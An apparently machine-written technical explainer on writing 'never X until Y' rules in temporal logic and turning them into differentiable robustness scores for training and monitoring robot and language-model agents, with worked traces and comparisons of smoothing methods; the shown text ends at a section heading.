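# Training AI agents on differentiable temporal logic rules

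## What is a temporal rule, and what does training an agent on one involve?

A temporal rule is a formula that separates acceptable from unacceptable behaviour by the order or timing of events. Computer scientists began writing such formulas in the late 1970s to state what concurrent programs must and must not do. Control engineers and roboticists later adopted them. More recently, researchers have applied them to language-model agents, which are programs in which a text-generating model selects which software tools to call and what inputs to give them.

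A robot arm that shares a workbench with a person might have to stay out of the person's zone until it has picked up a part. A software agent that looks after a customer database might have to wait for approval before it deletes records. Both rules follow the pattern "never X until Y", where X is "the arm is in the zone" or "the agent deletes records", and Y is "the arm has the part" or "approval has arrived". You can't tell whether the agent obeyed such a rule by looking at a single moment, because the answer depends on what happened earlier. A deletion may break the rule at step two but be allowed at step nine if approval arrived in between.

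### Traces, predicates and operators

The thing that a temporal rule judges is a trace: the recorded sequence of states or actions that an agent produces in one run. For the arm, that could be the position of the hand and the state of the gripper, sampled ten times a second. For the software agent it is the ordered list of tool calls with their results. A predicate is a basic test on one step of the trace, such as "outside the zone" or "approval received". Temporal operators then join predicates across steps:

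- *Always p* (written G p) holds if p is true at every step: "the arm always stays below its speed limit".
- *Eventually p* (F p) holds if p is true at one step or more: "the agent eventually sends a confirmation".
- *p until q* (p U q) holds if q is true at some step and p is true at every step before it: "the gripper stays closed until the part is over the tray".

### Strong until and weak until

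The obvious translation of "never X until Y", (not X) U Y, is slightly too strict because the operator U, which logicians call strong until, requires Y to happen eventually. Suppose the software agent opens three records, finds nothing that needs deleting, and stops, having received no approval and deleted nothing. Most people would say it kept the rule, but (not X) U Y is false on this trace because approval never came.

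Weak until, written W, drops that requirement. Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, a reference page for writing such formulas, gives p W q as equivalent to "always p, or p until q". So the rule is (not X) W Y. The strong and weak versions differ on exactly those traces where neither X nor Y ever happens.

Current work on agents uses both readings. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) formalises a travel-booking manual and uses weak until for the manual's first rule. The agent may not book a train or flight until it has checked the distance, and if it never checks, it may never book. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses the strong reading in its example, a refund policy that forbids refunds before approval and also requires an approval to occur. If the approver rejects the request and the agent correctly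 refunds nothing, the agent still violates the strong rule.

A sensible way to choose is to ask who controls Y. The arm picks up the part itself, so demanding that it do so is reasonable. Approval comes from somebody else, and strong until would blame the agent for that person's silence. (Xiao and colleagues have a general device for this: each of their rules pairs an assumption about the environment with a guarantee by the agent, and the agent answers for the guarantee only when the assumption holds.)

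Before anyone can check a rule of the form "p until q", they also need to decide whether p must hold at the step where q happens. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi), the usual reference for finite traces, requires p only at the steps before q. *Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Leung, Aréchiga and Pavone) requires p at the step of q as well. Suppose a robot arm must stay out of a zone until it grasps a part. If it enters the zone in the same sample in which it grasps the part, it keeps the rule under the first definition and breaks it under the second. The definitions give the same result for a log with one tool call per step, since an approval and a deletion can't share a step.

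The rule as written is also too broad, because one approval permits every later deletion, no matter what is deleted. Anand and colleagues avoid the equivalent problem by tracking each route separately, so that a distance check for Toronto–Chicago does not permit a booking for Toronto–Montreal. The database agent would likewise need a separate copy of the rule for each batch of records.

### Breaking a rule for good

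If the agent deletes records at step four without the approval a rule requires, nothing it does later can make the run comply. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines a safety property as a rule for which every violation becomes irreparable at some identifiable point in the run. A liveness property is a rule that any partial run can go on to satisfy, because the required event may still happen.

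A rule's wording can mislead readers about whether it is a safety rule or a liveness rule. In *Classifying Properties*, Naumovich and Clarke (2000) class "a communication socket must be created" as a liveness rule and "a socket must be created before any disk access" as a safety rule, although both seem to be about the same good thing. "Never X until Y" has the same form as the second rule, so weak until is a safety rule. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) groups it with "always" among the operators that hold unless a violation occurs within finite time. Alpern and Schneider split strong until into a safety part and a liveness part, which requires that Y eventually happen.

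"Safety" is a technical term here. Naumovich and Clarke reasonably object to it, because failing to do something can also be dangerous. For example, "The arm must eventually release a trapped hand" is not a safety rule in this sense.

Real agents stop, so their traces are finite. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that "liveness" is not quite the right term on finite traces, because the end of the trace settles every "eventually". Until then the verdict is provisional, so Xiao and colleagues distinguish provisional verdicts from permanent ones. For example, a rule that requires a confirmation after each refund stays pending until the confirmation comes or the session ends.

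The rule (not X) W Y only prohibits something, so an agent that does nothing satisfies it. Anand and colleagues note that their booking rules would accept an agent that checks the distance and then quits, so they add an "eventually" condition that requires a booking for the requested route to succeed before the agent finishes. They report that unassisted agents did often finish without booking anything. Any training method that scores only the prohibition also lets an agent satisfy it by doing nothing.

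### LTL, LTLf and STL

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is the oldest of the three languages that matter here. Its formulas apply to endless sequences of steps, which suits an operating system or a traffic light. LTLf uses the same syntax for finite traces, which can change a formula's meaning considerably. On an endless sequence, "always eventually p" means that p keeps recurring forever, but on a finite trace, as De Giacomo and Vardi show, it means only that p holds at the last step.

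Maler and Nickovic introduced signal temporal logic (STL) in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (2004). Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues, in *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018), describe it as an extension of LTL to continuous time and to predicates that can compare numbers. For example, "outside the zone" becomes "the distance from the hand to the zone is greater than 0". STL operators can also carry time windows, so an engineer can write "within 10 seconds" directly.

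| Language | Input | Predicates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL | endless sequence of steps | true or false | true or false |
| LTLf | finite trace | true or false | true or false |
| STL | real-valued signal, with times | a number against a threshold | true or false, and a numerical score |

The numerical score is called robustness. It is positive when the trace satisfies the rule and negative when the trace violates it, and its size shows by how much. Leung and colleagues see this as the decisive difference for training, because LTL works on discrete states and so is incompatible with methods that need derivatives, whereas robustness is a real number computed from real numbers. One drawback they note is that STL has no equivalent of LTL's well-developed theory of automata.

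### The rule as a three-state machine

An automaton is a finite set of states, updated at each step, that holds whatever a rule needs to know about the past. Every LTLf formula has an equivalent one. For "never X until Y" it needs three states:

```
                 Y
   WAITING ------------> RELEASED   (permanent)
      |
      |  X without Y
      v
   VIOLATED                         (permanent)
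```

Every run starts in "waiting" and stays there as long as neither X nor Y happens. Suppose the software agent lists some records, asks for approval, receives it and deletes the records. The states after the four steps are waiting, waiting, released, released. If the agent instead deletes the records at step three and receives approval at step four, the automaton enters "violated" at step three and stays there after the approval.

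Strong and weak until share this diagram, arrows and all. They differ in which states count as a pass when the trace ends: "released" alone for strong until, "released" or "waiting" for weak until. (Under Leung and colleagues' convention one arrow moves, since a step with both X and Y leads to "violated".)

This is useful in practice because, even after a thousand tool calls, a checker needs only the current state and the next call and can discard the rest of the trace. Xiao and colleagues' software stores the part of the formula still to be satisfied, which serves the same purpose as a state, and the computation needed for each check does not grow with the length of the trace.

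### Policy, reward, loss and gradient

A policy is the function that maps what an agent has observed to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. The arm's policy might be a small neural network that outputs motor commands, while the software agent's policy is the language model. In both, a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, determines the output, and training changes these numbers.

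A loss is a number that training is meant to reduce. Its gradient gives, for every parameter, how fast the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly, and training repeatedly moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Reinforcement learning is meant to increase a reward, a number that comes from outside the policy. The environment, or a program that grades the trace, provides the reward after the agent has acted. Reinforcement learning then makes the actions that preceded high rewards more likely, which doesn't require any information about how the reward was computed.

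A gradient can pass from a temporal rule back to the parameters only if every step in between is differentiable. The parameters affect the action, the action affects the next state, the state affects each predicate's margin (a number that is positive when the predicate holds and grows as the predicate gets further from failing), and the margins affect the score. For the arm, a simulator made of differentiable equations can make the whole chain differentiable. If the hand moves a millimetre directly away from the zone, for example, the margin grows by a millimetre.

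The database agent has no such chain because it either issues the delete call or doesn't, and the approval is either present or absent, so there is no small change for a derivative to measure. However, the probability that the model issues the call does vary smoothly, and several methods use this.

### Three ways to use a rule

The most direct use of a rule's score is to differentiate it. Leung and colleagues turn the robustness calculation into a computation graph, a network of elementary operations that standard deep-learning software can differentiate, and send gradients back through it to whatever produced the signal. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the size of the formula and at most with the square of the signal's length. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues, 2026) applies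 the idea to true-or-false rules by making the automaton differentiable and training with a logic loss, which falls as the model's outputs become more likely to satisfy the formula.

A rule can also serve as a reward. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) grade a finished trace of tool calls by the weighted share of rules it satisfies, and use that compliance score as the main part of the reward for a language model. The training method raises the probability of the sampled actions in proportion to their reward. It does not differentiate the score, so a grade from a black box would work as well.

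A rule can also be used without training, to check the agent at run time. Xiao and colleagues' monitor examines each proposed tool call before it executes, rejects any call that would permanently violate a rule, and sends the agent a short explanation. They tested it on customer-service tasks in seven domains, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. The share of forbidden requests that the system correctly blocked rose from 32% to 98%, while success on permitted tasks fell from 91% to 90%. Putting the procedures in the prompt instead blocked 94% of forbidden requests but lowered success on permitted tasks to 64%. These results are strong for a method that involves no learning, but the team compiled its rules from the benchmark's own procedures, so the test is little guide to what happens when a rule is written incorrectly. The monitor also leaves the model unchanged, so the old behaviour returns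 if the monitor is removed.

A gate also enforces prohibitions better than duties, because it can block a deletion but can't make someone give an approval. Elkoussy and Perez, who use the same rules both as a reward and as a gate, leave "eventually" rules out of the gate and score them after the run ends. Anand and colleagues go further by blocking the agent's "done" call while a duty is unmet and advising the agent on what to do next.

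Of these uses, only differentiating the score requires the rule to have a derivative. A reward only has to be a number, and a run-time check only has to return pass or fail. Even so, differentiable rules may be useful for the database agent as well as the robot arm. A graded score separates a near miss from a serious violation even when nobody differentiates it, and a language model's probabilities are smooth even though its tool calls are not. This leaves open which of these uses benefit from the rule's differentiability.

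## How does signal temporal logic turn "never X until Y" into a number?

STL gives every predicate a margin at every step, then combines the margins into one number with minima and maxima, following the structure of the formula. For the robot arm, the margin of "outside the zone" can be the signed distance in metres from the hand to the edge of the zone, which is 0.4 when the hand is 40 cm outside and −0.03 when it is 3 cm inside.

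Maler and Nickovic's original logic returned only true or false. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, explain why that is not enough for physical systems. If the limit is c, a reading slightly above c and a reading far above c get the same verdict, although a small adjustment would fix the first. To address this, they restated for STL a score that Fainekos and Pappas (2009) had defined for metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*. *Constrained Optimization for Hybrid System Falsification and Application to Conjunctive Synthesis* (2020) traces the idea to a 2006 paper by Fainekos and Pappas.

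Fainekos and Pappas measure the margin by signed distance, which is how deep the state lies inside the set where the predicate holds or, with a minus sign, how far outside. Donzé and Maler accept any function of the state that is non-negative exactly when the predicate holds, which is more convenient but gives a weaker guarantee about disturbances.

### Combining the margins

Write ρ(p, t) for the score of formula p at step t. Damera, Matheu and colleagues (2026), in *SparseMax-∂STL*, give these rules for sampled signals:

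| Formula | Score at step t |
|---|---|
| predicate | its margin at step t |
| not p | −ρ(p, t) |
| p and q | the smaller of ρ(p, t) and ρ(q, t) |
| p or q | the larger of ρ(p, t) and ρ(q, t) |
| always p, from a to b steps ahead | the minimum of ρ(p, ·) over steps t+a to t+b |
| eventually p, from a to b steps ahead | the maximum of ρ(p, ·) over steps t+a to t+b |
| p until q, from a to b steps ahead | the maximum, over steps j from t+a to t+b, of the smaller of ρ(q, j) and the minimum of ρ(p, ·) from t to j |

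In the last row, each step j is a candidate for the moment when q happens, called a witness. A witness counts only if q holds at j and p holds at every step up to j, so its value is the minimum of those scores. Only one witness has to count, so the formula takes the maximum value over all witnesses.

The trace has to last until the end of the time window, as *Neural Controller Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications Using Encoder-Decoder Structured Networks* (Hashimoto, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022) points out. "Never X until Y" has no deadline, so here the window is the whole trace.

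Weak until is "always p, or p until q", and "or" is a maximum. Let d be the margin from X (positive while the hand is outside the zone) and y the margin of Y. For a trace of n steps:

```
always = min( d_1, ..., d_n )
strong = max over j of  min( y_j, d_1, ..., d_j )
weak   = max( always, strong )
```

The list d_1, ..., d_j is the prefix of witness j. The prefix is closed, meaning it includes step j, so the rule still forbids X at the step where Y occurs.

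There is another way to write the same score:

```
weak = min over j of  max( d_j, y_1, ..., y_(j-1) )
```

At every step, either the hand is outside the zone or the arm had the part at an earlier step. Fainekos and Pappas call an operator like this "release", because Y releases the agent from its obligation. The two formulas give the same value on every trace, since minimum and maximum obey the same distributive laws as "and" and "or".

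### A trace worked by hand

Suppose a force sensor in the gripper shows whether the arm has the part, and a firm grip needs 5 newtons. Take Y's margin to be the force minus 5 N, divided by 5 N. An empty gripper then has margin −1, a grip of 8 N has 0.6 and one of 9 N has 0.8. Here are five samples of a run:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin from X (distance outside the zone, m) | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.03 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
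| Margin of Y (grip) | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Minimum distance so far | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Value of this step as witness | −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.03 | −0.03 |

The best witness value is −0.03, so strong until scores −0.03. "Always outside the zone" also scores −0.03, the minimum of the first row. The rule's score is the larger of these two, so it is also −0.03.

Only the third step determines this score. The score would be the same if the hand had started 5 cm from the zone instead of 40 cm, or had gripped the part twice as hard. If the hand had stayed 5 cm outside the zone at step 3, the score would be 0.05. If it had stayed 20 cm outside, the score would be 0.1, because the hand would then have come closest at step 2.

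If the gripper never closes in that last version, with 0.2 at step 3, strong until scores −1 and weak until scores 0.1. If the gripper closes at step 4 and the hand then goes half a metre into the zone at step 5, both forms of until score 0.1, because the hand may enter once the gripper has closed.

A short violation counts in full however long the run is. Damera and colleagues simulated a seven-joint arm beside a person, under the rule that the arm must stay out of the person's zone until it picks up a part. In their test runs the arm overshoots into the zone for 18 or 19 samples and then waits outside it for between 287 and 3,787 samples. The exact score is −0.05 at every length of wait. (Keeping this property when the minima and maxima become smooth is difficult.)

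The verdict can depend on whether the prefix includes the step where Y occurs. With distances of 0.4, 0.1, 0.2, −0.3 and −0.5 and the same grip margins as before, the score is −0.3 if the prefix includes that step and 0.1 if it stops one step earlier. Donzé and Maler include the step in their true-or-false definition but leave it out of their score. This is harmless when the distance varies continuously in time, because the values just before Y approach the value at Y. Peltomäki and Porres (2023), in *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models*, use the same pair of definitions on sampled signals, so the trace above breaks the rule but still scores 0.1. The mismatch is easy to fix, but anyone who copies an until formula from a paper should first check that its true-or-false definition and its score use the same prefix.

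### What the sign and the size guarantee

A non-zero score is always positive when the formula holds and negative when it fails. The proof starts with the predicates, where this is true by the definition of a margin, and works outwards. The minus sign for "not" flips the score's sign, just as "not" swaps true and false. A minimum is positive only if all its inputs are positive, which is when "and" and "always" hold. It is negative only if at least one input is negative, which is when they fail. The same argument with the roles of positive and negative swapped covers maxima, "or" and "eventually". Until uses only minima and maxima, so the sign is right for the whole formula.

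A score of exactly zero does not determine whether a rule is satisfied or violated. Fainekos and Pappas note that a point on the boundary of a set has signed distance zero whether or not the set includes its boundary. Peltomäki and Porres treat zero as violating the rule, because the smallest disturbance could cause a violation. Damera and colleagues treat it as satisfying the rule, so a hand exactly on the edge of the zone satisfies both "outside the zone" and its negation.

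The verdict stays the same as long as every margin in the trace changes by less than the size of the score. If each margin changes by at most δ, any minimum or maximum of those margins also changes by at most δ. The same is true of the final score, however deeply the formula nests minimums and maximums, so its sign can't change if δ is smaller than its size. In the worked trace, the arm still breaks the rule if every distance reading is off by 2 cm.

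Fainekos and Pappas prove this for disturbances of the state, so any signal that stays within |ρ| of the original at every moment gets the same verdict. Donzé and Maler's version covers disturbances of the margins, since their margins need not be distances. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) connects the two results. If no margin changes by more than L times the change in the state, neither does the score, so any state disturbance smaller than |ρ|/L leaves the verdict unchanged. For example, if an engineer divides all distances by 0.2 m, then L is 5 per metre. A hand 3 cm inside the zone scores −0.15, and dividing 0.15 by 5 per metre gives 0.03 m, or 3 cm.

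A negative score can also show how much a signal would have to change to satisfy a rule. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) applies the same minima and maxima to a more expressive logic. One of its rules requires a signal to stay within 0.5 of some constant level for eight time units. In the steadiest eight-unit stretch of the paper's example, the signal ranges from 1.75 to 3.0, which is 0.25 wider than the rule allows. The score is −0.125, and lowering the peak and raising the trough by 0.125 each would satisfy the rule.

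The score is a lower bound on the true tolerance, which may be larger. Fainekos and Pappas give the example of a signal that stays at 0 under the rule "always between −1 and 2, or between −2 and 1". The signal could move by almost 2 in either direction without breaking the rule, but each half of the "or" has a margin of only 1, so the score is 1. They show that the score is exact for a satisfied formula built only from "and" and "always", and they identify the maximum inside "until" as one reason the score can be too low.

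The score measures the signal only at the sampled times. A hand that is 10 cm outside the zone at one sample and 30 cm outside at the next may have cut through a corner of the zone in between. Fainekos and Pappas derive conditions that rule this out, which amount to sampling fast enough that the signal can't travel further between samples than the score allows.

### What the size does not measure

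The score doesn't measure harm. A hand 3 cm inside the zone scores −0.03 whether the zone is empty or somebody is working there. Duration doesn't affect the score either, so a hand that stays 3 cm inside for an hour before the pick scores better than one that dips 4 cm inside for a single sample.

It also doesn't account for timing errors. Donzé and Maler draw three signals that satisfy "x is positive at some point in the window" and have equal scores. One is positive for much of the window, one spikes briefly, and one becomes positive just before the window closes, so a slight delay would make it fail.

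"Never X until Y" has the same weakness. Suppose the arm's distances from the zone are 0.4, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and −0.5, and the gripper closes at step 4. The arm enters the zone one step after it has the part, and the score is 0.1. If the gripper closes one step later, the score drops to −0.5. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, because the delay changes the grip margin at step 4 from 0.6 to −1, which is far more than 0.1. But an engineer who reads 0.1 as "10 cm to spare" would not expect a one-step delay to matter. Donzé and Maler therefore define a second score, time robustness, which measures how far events can shift earlier or later before the verdict changes.

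The score is also not a probability, because it describes a single trace, which either satisfies the rule or doesn't. A score of 0.1 m is a comfortable margin if the hand's position varies by 1 cm from run to run, but useless if it varies by 20 cm. If an engineer can show that disturbances never move the signal by more than δ, and the score exceeds δ, then every run complies, but the engineer has to establish δ separately. An average score can also hide violations. Hashimoto and colleagues train a neural controller to maximise the expected score, and an average of 0.4 could come from ten runs at 0.4 or from nine runs at 0.5 and one at −0.5, which breaks the rule.

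### Margins in different units

A minimum compares its inputs, so they have to be comparable. Suppose the arm must also stay below 0.25 m/s near the person, and at some point it moves at 0.30 m/s. Its speed margin is then −0.05 m/s. Here is what happens when "and" joins this rule to the zone rule from the worked trace:

| How the engineer expresses the margins | Zone rule | Speed rule | Which rule sets the minimum |
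|---|---|---|---|
| metres; metres per second | −0.03 | −0.05 | speed |
| millimetres; metres per second | −30 | −0.05 | zone |
| distance ÷ 0.20 m; speed ÷ 0.25 m/s | −0.15 | −0.2 | speed |
| distance ÷ 0.10 m; speed ÷ 0.25 m/s | −0.3 | −0.2 | zone |

The verdict is the same in every row, because multiplying or dividing by a positive number never changes a sign. But the rule that sets the minimum changes, and a training method that tries to raise the minimum works on that rule first. Switching from metres to millimetres shouldn't affect which rule that is. Chalupa and colleagues warn that a score that mixes units has no direct physical meaning, and they recommend first dividing every quantity by a known operating range. The divisors still act as priorities. Dividing distances by 0.10 m instead of 0.20 m doubles the weight of each centimetre inside the zone.

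Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, call this the scale problem. They work on falsification, the automated search for an input that makes a system break its rule. One of their rules for a car is that whenever the engine exceeds 4,000 revolutions per minute (rpm), the speed must exceed 20. The rule's score at each moment is the larger of 4,000 − rpm and speed − 20. At 3,000 rpm and a speed of 15, the score is 1,000, and no speed a car can reach would change it. Measuring the engine in revolutions per hour makes the imbalance sixty times worse. Their algorithm chooses which half of the rule to work on at each stage instead of merging the two scores, and changing the units barely affected it in their experiments.

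Damera and colleagues divide each distance or speed margin by its threshold, so going 1 cm into a zone with a 20 cm radius scores −0.05. They also give the optimiser each top-level rule as a separate constraint instead of taking a minimum across these rules.

Scaling the finished score is less effective than scaling the margins. Peltomäki and Porres consider a rule that a car must either stay below a speed of 50 for 10 seconds or exceed 2,700 rpm at some point within 30 seconds. A car that never exceeds a speed of 5 or 1,000 rpm scores 45, from the speed half. Dividing by the largest score that either half could produce, 2,100, gives 0.02, which suggests that the car barely satisfied the rule. Their method instead divides by the largest score possible for the half that set the result, 50, and gives 0.9. This describes the car better, but the method still chooses between the halves in raw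 units, so the larger unit can still mask the smaller one. They also set the scaled score of every violation to zero. This is harmless in a search for failures, which can stop at the first one, but a training method that has to move away from a violation needs a score that reflects its severity.

### Predicates that are only true or false

Donzé and Maler write true as +1 and false as −1. With these values, the minima and maxima reproduce ordinary logic, so the score can only be +1 or −1. Suppose the database agent lists some records, asks for approval, deletes the records and then receives the approval. Over these four steps, the margins from X are 1, 1, −1, 1 and those of Y are −1, −1, −1, 1, so the agent scores −1 on the rule. An agent that deletes the whole database without asking also scores −1.

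This gives an optimiser no direction for improvement. A small change to the agent either leaves the score at −1 or flips it to +1, so the slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. For this reason, *Constrained Optimization for Hybrid System Falsification and Application to Conjunctive Synthesis* rejects true-or-false verdicts for hill-climbing, a search by small improvements. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a speed limit of 120. Two of their signals obey the limit, so a true-or-false verdict can't separate them, but a graded score shows that the second comes closer to breaking it.

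The disturbance guarantee becomes empty too. A score of 1 survives any change in the margins smaller than 1, but a true-or-false margin can only change by 2. Other constants don't help: Leung and colleagues score "true" as a fixed positive number and Fainekos and Pappas as +∞, and neither choice shows how nearly an approval arrived. (Many events in software have no natural margin, which becomes a serious limit for language-model agents.)

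If only one of the two predicates is reduced to true or false, the score still contains some of the information. For example, if a switch that reports only "open" or "closed" replaces the arm's force sensor, the grip margins in the worked trace become −1, −1, −1, 1, 1. The score is still −0.03, and moving the hand outwards at step 3 still raises it.

The switch does worse with the other possible repair, gripping the part before entering the zone. Suppose the hand is half a metre inside the zone at step 3. With the force sensor, a weak grip of 4 N at step 2 has a margin of −0.2 and raises the score from −0.5 to −0.2. With the switch, the score stays at −0.5 until the gripper closes completely.

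## How is the number made differentiable, and what does each method lose?

The exact score has a gradient almost everywhere. Each minimum or maximum returns one of its inputs, so on the worked trace the score equals the distance at step 3. Its derivative is 1 with respect to that distance and 0 with respect to the other nine margins. The derivative is undefined only where two inputs tie.

The whole gradient falls on one step of one predicate. An optimiser that follows it moves the hand outwards at step 3 but not at step 2, where the hand is only 10 cm from the zone. Once the hand is further out at step 3 than at step 2, the gradient switches to step 2. Mehdipour, Belta and Vasile (2019) call this locality in *Average based Robustness for Continuous Time Signal Temporal Logic*. They also describe masking, which means that progress on other parts of the formula doesn't change the score. If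 the hand were equally close to the zone at steps 2 and 3, moving it outwards at only one of them would not improve the score, even though that is half of the repair.

Smoothing replaces each minimum and maximum with a function that responds to more than one input. Every such function is inaccurate for some inputs, and the methods differ in the direction of this error and in how they distribute the gradient among the inputs.

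### Log-sum-exp and the wrong sign

Pant, Abbas and Mangharam (2017), in *Smooth Operator*, used the most common replacement, log-sum-exp. For inputs a_1 to a_m and a positive number β, the sharpness, it is:

```
smooth max =  (1/β) ln( e^(βa_1) + ... + e^(βa_m) )
smooth min = −(1/β) ln( e^(−βa_1) + ... + e^(−βa_m) )
```

The exponential of the largest input dominates the sum in the first line, and the logarithm undoes the exponential. The smooth maximum exceeds the true maximum by at most ln(m)/β, and the smooth minimum falls below the true minimum by at most the same amount. Both errors are largest when all the inputs are equal. The derivative of the smooth maximum with respect to a_i is e^(βa_i) divided by the sum (for the minimum, each exponent has a minus sign). These derivatives are all positive and add to 1, so every step gets some of the gradient.

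The errors add up through a formula. In *Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic*, Welikala, Lin and Antsaklis (2023) show that each operator adds its own error range to the worst range among its inputs. Strong until on a five-step trace has minima over at most six inputs and one maximum over five witnesses. At sharpness 10, the minima can be 0.18 too low and the maximum 0.16 too high. A trace with an exact score of −0.03 could therefore get a smoothed score anywhere from −0.21 to +0.13.

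The worked trace, where the hand goes 3 cm into the zone before the arm grips the part, does get a positive score. The calculation is shorter for strong until:

```
Witness 4: grip 0.6; distances 0.4, 0.1, −0.03, 0.3
   sum of e^(−10a) = 0.002 + 0.018 + 0.368 + 1.350 + 0.050 = 1.788
   smooth min      = −ln(1.788)/10 = −0.058

Witness 5: grip 0.8; distances 0.4, 0.1, −0.03, 0.3, 0.5
   sum of e^(−10a) = 1.793
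   smooth min      = −ln(1.793)/10 = −0.058

Witnesses 1 to 3: about −1 each, because the gripper is empty

Maximum over the five witnesses
   sum of e^(10a)  = 0.559 + 0.558 + (almost 0) = 1.117
   smooth max      = ln(1.117)/10 = +0.011
```

The cause is a tie between witnesses 4 and 5. Both have step 3 in their prefix, so the same violation sets both values. When two inputs are equal, log-sum-exp returns their shared value plus ln(2)/10, or about 0.07, which is enough to turn −0.058 positive. The error is larger with weak until, because "always outside the zone" adds a third equal value and raises the score to +0.052.

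Each additional step at which the arm holds the part adds another tied witness. Damera and colleagues prove that, in general, if n witnesses tie at an exact value of −δ and the inner minima are at most e too low, the smoothed score is at least −δ − e + ln(n)/β. Raising the sharpness β to 30 gives the worked trace a score of −0.008, which has the correct sign, but a longer tie would need an even higher sharpness. As β grows, the gradient also concentrates again on a single step.

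The smoothed score also depends on how an engineer writes the rule. The previous section's other formula for weak until, a minimum over steps of maxima, gives the same score as the first on every trace when neither is smoothed. With log-sum-exp at sharpness 10, it gives −0.058 on this trace, which has the right sign. But it can get the sign wrong on other traces. If the grip stays just short of firm for several steps and the hand then enters the zone, the smoothed maximum of those tied, slightly negative values can make the score positive.

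Pant and colleagues allow for the error by requiring the smoothed score to exceed its error bound. This works only if whoever uses the score applies that requirement. An optimiser that accepts any positive score would accept the worked trace.

### Scores that err on the low side

A sound score is never positive on a trace that breaks the rule. The simplest way to make the score sound is to subtract ln(m)/β, the most a smooth maximum can exceed the exact one, from every smooth maximum. The smooth minimum and maximum are then never above the exact ones. Neither is the score of the whole formula, because lowering the inputs of a minimum or maximum never raises its output. On the worked trace, the score falls from 0.011 to −0.150. The gradient doesn't change, because the correction is a constant.

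The method is conservative, giving a score of −0.150, well below the true −0.03. It could also give a negative score to a trace that satisfies the rule by a small margin, and an optimiser would then reject that trace.

Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin (2020), in *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control*, keep the log-sum-exp minimum and replace the maximum with a weighted average, the softmax mean:

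```
smooth max = ( a_1 e^(βa_1) + ... + a_m e^(βa_m) ) / ( e^(βa_1) + ... + e^(βa_m) )
```

An average can't exceed its largest input, so this score is sound at any sharpness. Tied witnesses no longer inflate it either, because the average of two equal numbers is that number. The worked trace scores −0.058, much closer to the true value than −0.150. Welikala and colleagues bound the error by (a_1 − a_m) / (1 + e^(β(a_1 − a_2))/(m − 1)), where a_1, …, a_m are the inputs in descending order. The bound is small when the largest input is well above the others.

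The derivative of the smooth maximum with respect to a_i is the log-sum-exp weight times 1 + β(a_i − smooth max), so it is negative for any input more than 1/β below the smooth maximum. For example, two witnesses worth 0.5 and 0.2 have a smooth maximum of 0.486 at sharpness β = 10. Raising the weaker one to 0.3 lowers the smooth maximum to 0.476, because the weaker witness now has more weight in the average. An optimiser would therefore lower the weaker witness's value, even if that witness was the better one to develop.

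Welikala and colleagues also try the reverse pairing, with a softmax mean for the minimum and log-sum-exp for the maximum. That score is never negative on a trace that satisfies the rule, so any negative score means a real violation, which makes this pairing suitable for finding failures.

### What a score for learning should satisfy

Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020) prove in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* that a smooth score can't avoid these errors altogether if it must meet three reasonable demands. Its sign must be correct whether the rule is satisfied or violated, it must be smooth everywhere, and combining equal values must return that value (idempotence).

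The proof needs only an "and" of two margins, a and b. When b is positive, the combined score has to change sign as a passes through zero, so it equals 0 at a = 0 for every positive b. A smooth score therefore has zero slope in the b direction at the point where both margins are 0, and by the same argument it has zero slope in the a direction. Its slope along the diagonal, where a = b, must then also be zero. But idempotence requires the score to rise along the diagonal exactly as fast as the margins do, so no method can be smooth, idempotent and always correct in sign. Log-sum-exp is smooth, but it isn't idempotent and doesn't always preserve the correct sign.

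Varnai and Dimarogonas require only a weaker form of smoothness, which allows kinks where inputs tie for the minimum. They also require the score to lie between the smallest and largest inputs, to scale with its inputs, and to have a property they call shadow-lifting. Shadow-lifting means that when all margins are equal, raising any one of them raises the score, so partial repairs are credited.

They then construct an "and" that meets all these demands. Let s be the smallest input and r_i = (a_i − s)/s:

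```
s < 0:   weighted average of  s·e^(r_i),  with weights e^(ν r_i)
s > 0:   weighted average of  a_i,        with weights e^(−ν r_i)
s = 0:   0
```

A larger ν brings the score closer to the exact minimum. However, the method loses monotonicity, so raising a margin can lower the score. The paper shows that this is unavoidable for any "and" with all these properties. For example, if one margin stays at −1 while the other rises from −1, the score first improves and later falls back towards −1, so a large improvement can earn a lower score than a small one.

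The experiment used the score as a reward in reinforcement learning, so it was never differentiated. The only task was for a simulated point robot to keep visiting two small discs, each at least once every four seconds. Each combination of score and starting guidance had 25 runs. Successful runs reached satisfaction 20–25% sooner with the new, shadow-lifting score than with the exact score. But without guidance, only 60% of runs with the new score found a feasible solution, compared with 84% with the exact score. With weak or strong guidance, every run succeeded with both scores.

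### Averages that keep the sign

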